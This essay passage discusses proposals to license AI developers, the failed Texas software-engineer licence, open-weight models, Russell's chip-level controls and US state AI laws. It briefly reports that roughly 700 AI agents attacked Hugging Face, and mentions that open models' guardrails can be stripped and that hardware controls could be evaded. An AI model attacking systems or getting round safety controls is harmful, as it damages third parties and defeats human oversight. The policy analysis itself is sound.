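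Strümke and colleagues want a mandatory licence for everyone who develops medium- or high-risk AI. National organisations would keep registers of developers and maintain the code, and developers who broke it could lose their licences. They argue that an employer would then have little hope of replacing a developer who refused to break the code, because it would know that all developers followed the same one. Judging by the game, this works only if developers also believe that other developers follow the code. A board could encourage that belief by publishing its decisions.

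The three see the same dilemma among companies, since one that slows down for ethical reasons may lose ground to its rivals. They would solve it through developers. If no company could hire developers willing to do the harmful work, none could gain by ordering it. They also want legislation, and they acknowledge that professional codes may have less effect than they hope.

### Narrower and looser proposals

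One difficulty for any licence is deciding who counts as an AI developer. Ní Fhaoláin and Hines (2020), in *Could regulating the creators deliver trustworthy AI?*, largely avoid it by regulating a single role, the "AI Architect", who would certify a product much as a chartered civil engineer does. A company would need the architect's certificate to put a "Trustworthy AI" stamp on the product. An architect who certified carelessly could face disciplinary and court action, which would give her a reason to resist pressure from her employer. But the paper does not propose banning the sale of unstamped products, so a company could perhaps skip both the stamp and the architect. The other engineers on the team would gain no protection of their own.

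Jacob Turner, a barrister, suggested professional regulation for AI designers in his book *Robot Rules* (2019). In December 2023 he and Tristan Goodman, an AI policy specialist, published *To control AI, we should regulate humans* in the Law Society Gazette. They define the profession by what people do, and would regulate any individual who "develops AI systems in the course of business", by which they mean anyone paid to do it. Their rules would cover a salaried developer at a charity and might cover a paid university researcher, whom Sharma would exempt. Neither scheme would cover a volunteer.

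Turner and Goodman take their definition from British financial services, where regulators cover people by function because job titles vary so much. Those regulators also cover employers, and Turner and Goodman want the same for AI. They answer the objection that regulation would slow growth by arguing that it would help British firms compete on quality, as it has helped the country's lawyers and accountants. In his book, Turner also proposed a code, similar to a driving licence, for members of the public who use AI.

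Rob Reich, a Stanford philosopher, puts more trust in reputation. His model is CRISPR gene editing. Jennifer Doudna, one of CRISPR's inventors, helped persuade biomedical researchers to adopt a moratorium on editing human eggs, sperm and embryos. When a researcher edited embryos anyway, Reich told Stanford HAI, colleagues shunned him and journals would not publish his work. Reich doubts that an AI researcher who built a system to predict criminality from faces would lose any professional opportunities.

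He wants leading AI scientists to speak up for a code, and outside auditors and review boards to back it, but he does not ask for individual licences. His example also supports legal penalties, because the moratorium did not stop the researcher, whom the Chinese government eventually imprisoned.

### The British Computer Society

BCS, which has about 70,000 members and a Royal Charter, is the largest organisation among these supporters. In its 2024 paper, it said that every technologist in a high-stakes role, particularly in AI, should be a registered professional, and that chief executives should share accountability. BCS went further in its manifesto for that year's general election, as UKAuthority's *BCS advocates that unethical tech leaders should be struck off* reported. It promised to set an example by revoking the chartered status of any member found in breach of its code after the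 inquiry into Horizon, the faulty Post Office software that led to the wrongful convictions of hundreds of sub-postmasters. But someone who loses chartered status can still work in computing, so the sanction is closer to ACM's than to a medical board's.

BCS's *Trustworthy Technology* (2025) recommends a more practical route, which is to require registration for every technology job in the public sector, including contractors' jobs, starting with senior staff. This falls short of a licence to practise, because unregistered people could still work for private clients, but the government could probably introduce much of it just by acting as an employer and customer.

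BCS supports the idea with a YouGov poll of 2,202 British adults, 82% of whom agreed that people in high-impact AI roles should have to be chartered or registered. BCS paid for the poll and runs the register it wants the government to use, so it has an interest in the result. The poll is good evidence that the public wants somebody to be accountable, but it cannot show whether registered engineers build safer systems.

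BCS still wants the government to require AI practitioners to register, but the government has begun to build a profession of AI assurers, who check systems that other people have made. The government's September 2025 plans include a code of ethics for assurers, according to BCS's *Government launches Roadmap to Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance*. In June 2026 the government launched a consortium with BCS to develop the field, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026).

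Emma Logan, the deputy president of BCS, set out its latest position in Edinburgh on 24 September 2026. *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that she compared AI with medicine, law and engineering, and referred to a July incident in which roughly 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. She said that AI assurance had reached the point at which society normally builds standards and independent scrutiny around the people responsible.

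Unlike an employee, an outside assurer can fail a system without losing her job. But if the developer chooses and pays her, it can replace her with a more lenient assurer next time.

### Did these proposals come from Russell?

None of these supporters presents the idea as Russell's. The papers by Strümke and colleagues and by Ní Fhaoláin and Hines do not cite him, and none of the 153 notes in Turner's chapter on regulating AI's creators names him. Turner and Goodman's article, Reich's interview and the BCS papers do not mention him either. Sharma bases her case on the history of medicine and accounting and on other legal scholarship, and does not appear to draw on him.

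Turner almost certainly reached his view independently, because he wrote in 2018, before Russell called for professional codes in *Human Compatible*. The later authors don't cite Russell, but this is weaker evidence of independence, since he had by then made his case in newspapers and on the BBC. They could easily have reached the same view without him, because nearly all of them start from the same comparison with doctors. That shared starting point also means their agreement supports licensing less than the same number of separate arguments would. Most of them go further than Russell and want a licence or registration that an individual engineer could lose.

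## Can licensing work when AI is open source, global and changing fast?

The United States has already tried to license people who build software. Texas began licensing software engineers in 1998, and the national exam for them ended in 2019 because too few candidates took it.

### Texas and the software engineering exam

In June 1998 the Texas Board of Professional Engineers became the first state board to make software engineering a field it could license. It asked ACM and the IEEE Computer Society to help with an exam. The board's representatives told an ACM panel that they wanted to license software engineers to assure public safety. According to *Not Now, Not Like This*, an account of ACM's position in its own magazine, the panel decided that no licence then possible could do that. Programs had no equivalent of the building codes that building designs have to satisfy.

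ACM's Council voted against licensing in May 1999, calling it premature. In June 2000 it left a joint committee with the IEEE Computer Society because the committee's work had become too closely tied to licensing. White and Simons (2002) gave two main reasons in *ACM's Position on the Licensing of Software Engineers*. First, the only legal route to a licence was to become a Professional Engineer, which meant passing exams in subjects such as fluid mechanics and thermodynamics. Second, the public would take a licence as a promise of reliable software, and nobody knew enough to make that promise.

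An ACM task force on safety-critical software then reached the same conclusion unanimously. Its chairs, Knight and Leveson, pointed out in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* (2002) that the industrial exemption would excuse virtually everyone who wrote such software. Legal challenges from candidates had also led examiners to use only multiple-choice questions, a poor test of whether someone can design a safe system. Knight and Leveson wanted alternatives considered, including independent inspection of software and the products containing it, which is close to the product approval Russell now asks for.

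Kennedy and Vardi (2002), two computer scientists at Rice University in Houston, looked at the results after four years. They had been sceptical from the start, and reported in *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing* that licensing had had "practically no effect, either positive or negative". No student had asked them about it. The only change they could point to at Rice was that they had renamed their software engineering course "software construction".

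David Parnas, a computer scientist who has argued for licensing for decades, explains results like these by pointing to the lack of "demand-side legislation", meaning a law that reserves certain products or services for licence holders. Without such a law, he writes in *Software Engineering* (Parnas, 2021), progress on licensing hardly matters. He compares software developers with electricians, who in many places need a licence to rewire someone else's house because bad wiring starts fires. As an example of how software can be as dangerous, he cites the Boeing 737 MAX, whose badly designed software is blamed for two crashes that killed hundreds of people.

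The national software engineering exam suffered from the same lack of demand. Texas had closed its experience-only route to a licence in 2006, and until 2013 candidates had to sit an exam in some other branch of engineering. The Texas board, two IEEE bodies and the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) developed the new exam. NCEES, the council that runs American engineering exams, announced in 2018 that only 81 people had taken it in five sittings and that April 2019 would be the last. NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) reports that the April 2017 exams had 15 first-time candidates in software, compared with 317 in chemical engineering and 55 in naval architecture and marine engineering. An NCEES official told NSPE that it was hard to get people to take an exam if the state boards weren't regulating the profession.

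In *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States*, Hadley (2022) concludes that this history "paints a bleak picture" for licensing AI developers. The history does show that few engineers will sit an exam their jobs don't require. But nearly everyone in Texas could go on building software without a licence, so the scheme was in practice closer to certification. It did not test what Parnas wants or Sharma's plan, under which unlicensed commercial work would be illegal.

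ACM's doubt about exams applies more directly to AI. In 1999 no test could show that a person would write safe programs. A test for people who train AI models would be even harder to devise, because an examiner can read a program but can't read a trained model in the same way.

### Definitions, exams, closed shops and borders

When Schneier read Sharma's plan in 2024, he could see its appeal, but licensing had never seemed feasible to him and he wasn't sure that it had become so. He didn't give reasons, but the readers who commented on his post raised most of the practical objections.

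One signal-processing engineer asked whether building a filter for a motor control would count as AI because some academic had once called the technique that. Knight and Leveson had asked much the same about software, including whether a law would cover testers, project managers, or anyone who uses a spreadsheet.

A law would avoid that question if it required one licensed professional to sign off on each high-risk AI system, as an engineer does on a bridge design. Legislators would still have to decide which systems need the signature. That seems manageable, since California already identifies the most advanced models by the amount of computation used to train them.

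Rapid change is a problem for examiners. Knight and Leveson reported that updating a licensing exam typically took three years, and that most states' licences were valid for life. Someone who graduated in 1970 and had learned nothing since could still hold one. Parnas would test lasting abilities instead of knowledge of current tools. He writes in *Software Engineering—Missing in Action* (2011) that engineers study basic mathematics and science so that they can tell when a new development justifies a new procedure.

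Parts of AI change slowly. An engineer who cannot tell whether test questions have leaked into a model's training data will overrate the model, just as they would have ten years ago. An exam could cover this kind of judgement, along with statistics, security and honest reporting. Nobody yet knows how to build a system that is certain to stay under human control, as Russell has said since 2019, so an exam could not cover that.

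Several of Schneier's readers expected a closed shop, in which licence holders limit entry and raise their own pay. Kennedy and Vardi had similarly feared that if Texas let only licence holders advise companies on software, most of the leading researchers would have to stop advising them. Another reader answered Schneier's critics by citing the driving licence, which has no quota and so keeps out only people who fail the test.

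This reply works best if the test is fairly easy, but an easy test may do little for safety. Knight and Leveson expected the test to be easy, because engineering exams aim only at "minimal competence" and nobody would accept a licence that shut many people out of a trade already short of workers. A licence with an easy exam could still be worth having if the board used its power to withdraw it, because the board could then strike off careless engineers without keeping competent ones out.

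The last common objection is that companies would move the work to a country without licences. Aviation offers a partial answer, because a foreign aircraft maker needs American approval to sell its aircraft to American airlines, wherever its engineers work. Parnas's demand-side law could also make a licensed engineer's signature a condition of sale. Russell also rejects the claim that regulation would give China the lead. According to Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), a summary of a question-and-answer session that January, he said China has perhaps the strictest AI regulation in the world. But China's rules mostly bind companies that offer AI services, so they are a better precedent for Russell's rules on products than for a licence to practise.

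### Who signs when AI writes the code?

Schneier's readers were writing when people still wrote most software. In October 2026 Anthropic reported in a securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Daily code contributions per engineer were more than 45 times the 2024 level. Engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing it line by line.

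This would strain the American rule that an engineer must at least have closely directed any work she seals. An engineer who spent ten minutes a day checking code in 2024 would need seven and a half hours to check 45 times as much today at the same speed. She presumably checks much of it less closely or has another AI system check it.

Licensing Claude would make no sense. Losing a licence is a penalty because it harms a person's income and reputation, and a model has no career to lose. The obvious person to license is whoever approves the release, as in Sharma's plan. But AI is taking over more than coding. Anthropic estimated in a September 2026 post that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision. A licensing board would therefore have to specify which checks a person must make herself rather than leave to AI.

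AI labour also weakens the idea that engineers could restrain their employers by refusing to do harmful work. Strümke and colleagues expected a company to give up if no developer would do the job, but the company may not need a willing developer if a model can do it. An engineer's refusal could still restrain the company if the law required her signature before release, since a model could not provide it.

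### Open source and open weights

A condition of sale does not apply to a model that its makers give away. Some companies publish a model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. The best of these open-weight models are not far behind the best closed ones. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the gap on 3 December at about three months for China's Kimi K3.1 Pro and about six for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model. In cybersecurity the gap was six to seven months in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). If those gaps hold, an ability that a licensed engineer keeps behind a company's safeguards today will probably be available in a free, downloadable model within a year.

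A volunteer who fixes a bug in an open-source training tool has little need for a licence, because she does not decide what anyone trains with it and the project's maintainers can reject her change. Neither Sharma's plan nor Turner and Goodman's would cover her.

The case for licensing is much stronger for whoever approves publishing a powerful model's weights, because nobody can recall them afterwards. Both plans would probably cover an employee who approved such a release at a company like Meta. Training such a model takes a large organisation, which a regulator can easily find. But an American board would have no power over the engineers in China who released Kimi.

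Licensing is least practical for people who modify an open-source model's weights. Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, told a Senate forum that anyone can trivially remove such a model's "guardrails", the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. Someone who did this at home, unpaid, would need no licence under either plan. A legislature could require one, but the requirement would then also cover students and hobbyists who adapt models for harmless purposes. The board would usually learn of the dangerous cases only after something had gone wrong.

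The best-known critics from the open-source side have mainly attacked rules on models and companies. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, was answering a white paper that proposed licences for developing the most advanced models. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, argues as follows:

1. A model is a general-purpose tool, like a computer or a pen, so nobody can guarantee that it will never do harm.
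2. To prevent misuse, regulators would have to let the public reach it only through a restricted service such as ChatGPT.
3. The few people with access to the full model would then have far more power than everyone else.
4. Others would want that power badly enough to steal the model, or to spend about $100 million training their own.

He adds that a board deciding who may build such models could become the most powerful group in the world. He would regulate the uses of AI instead, especially in high-risk settings such as medicine. He says that developing a model cannot be harmful because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. This argument is weak because developers use their models internally well before releasing them.

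Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, also wants rules for applications of AI rather than for the underlying technology. In *Keep Open Source Free*, he objects to the reporting duties that the EU's AI Act places on companies developing general models, including those that plan to release them openly. He says some companies exaggerate AI's risks because they would rather not compete with open source. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, which was publishing open-weight models, made a similar accusation in the Financial Times in October 2023 and called regulating AI research counterproductive.

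Howard's worry about concentrated power applies less to a licence that individual engineers hold and can take to a rival company. A licence to practise might even fit his preference for regulating use. One of Schneier's readers suggested licensing the engineers who apply AI models for particular clients, much as doctors prescribe drugs that companies make. If a hospital installed an open-weight model to help with diagnosis, a licensed engineer would be responsible for it, whoever had trained or modified it. People could still publish and modify models freely, but the scheme would not stop a criminal from running one in private.

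### Russell on lawbreakers and hardware

Russell answers the point about criminals on page 253 of *Human Compatible*, where he writes that evasion is no reason to do without regulation, since "we have laws against murder even though they are often circumvented". He concedes that evasion creates a serious policing problem, and that the world is already losing the battle against malware and cybercrime.

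The comparison is a good reply to the objection that a licence is useless unless everyone obeys. The developers of Sharma's failed pandemic tools were not criminals, and most would presumably have followed a rule. The comparison is less convincing for the disasters that worry Russell most. A law against murder works if it makes murder rare, but a single release of an uncontrollable AI system might be enough to cause such a disaster.

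In December 2023 Russell proposed that every copy of an open-source system register itself and contain code that lets a regulator shut it down. Someone who can remove a model's guardrails could probably remove that code too.

Russell's more ambitious answer is to put the control in the hardware. At the end of his Senate testimony, *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023), he says that policing the spread of software seems essentially impossible, but that very few companies can make advanced chips, in factories that cost tens of billions of dollars. He describes two ways that chips could check each program before running it and reject any that failed.

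In the simpler scheme, the chip checks for the cryptographic signature of an authorised producer, as many web browsers already do. In the other, the program comes with a mathematical proof that it has certain safety properties. Finding such a proof may be very hard, but a chip can verify it quickly, just as checking a solved sudoku is faster than solving it. This check does not depend on who wrote the program, so nobody has to license the author.

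Only the simpler version looks possible for today's AI, and it does not avoid licensing, because somebody must decide which producers to authorise, which amounts to licensing them. The second version would avoid licensing, but nobody can yet prove the relevant properties of a large neural network.

Russell still supported the idea in January 2026. Stellar Moments reports that he had consulted hardware architects and security experts, among others, and found them "reasonably optimistic". But *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that hardware controls may need unusually reliable protection against tampering, because a company or government that secretly evaded them could gain a large economic or military advantage. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists the efficient design of such controls and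 their integration into computing infrastructure as future work. Older computers would still run whatever their owners liked, and Russell calls the changeover a huge effort for governments, industry and users.

### What American states have chosen

Legislators in California, New York and Illinois have put duties on large AI developers but not required individual engineers to hold a licence. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) set out the main requirements.

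| Law | In force | Main duties on large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 |

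These laws also do not require product approval. Russell has recently put more emphasis on making companies liable for the harm their products do. According to Stellar Moments, he expects companies that face large claims to buy insurance, and insurers to require safety procedures. Early electrical wiring caused so many fires that insurers set up Underwriters Laboratories, which still certifies products.

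California's whistleblower rules come closest to what a professional code would do for an engineer. They protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. If such an employee has good reason to think her company is creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or has broken the law, the company may not punish her for telling the state's attorney general, the federal authorities or a manager with power to act. Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously within the company.

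A code would tell her to put the public first, and these rules make it less risky for her to do so. But the law defines a catastrophe as something that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage, so an engineer who discovers that a hiring tool discriminates would need to rely on other laws for protection. The rules also allow her to report but don't require it, so a colleague who keeps quiet faces no penalty under them.

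The earlier game with two developers shows why that matters. Suppose legal protection cuts the loss from refusing alone from 14 to 3, and accepting carries no penalty. If the other developer accepts, A still does better by accepting, which gives her −1 instead of −3. Now suppose she can refuse and report the company, and a successful report stops the feature and brings her payoff back to 0. If the report succeeds with probability *p*, her expected payoff is −3(1 − *p*), which is better than −1 only when *p* is above two-thirds. Protection therefore works best when the authorities are likely to act on her report.

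According to Stellar Moments, the 2026 policy priorities of IASEAI, Russell's own association, include limits on lethal autonomous weapons, possibly with a binding principle for its members like the American Medical Association's rule that doctors must not take part in executions. Even in medicine, that rule has conflicted with state law. When North Carolina's medical board threatened to discipline doctors who broke it, the state's supreme court ruled in 2009 that the board had no power to do so, because state law required a doctor to be present at executions.
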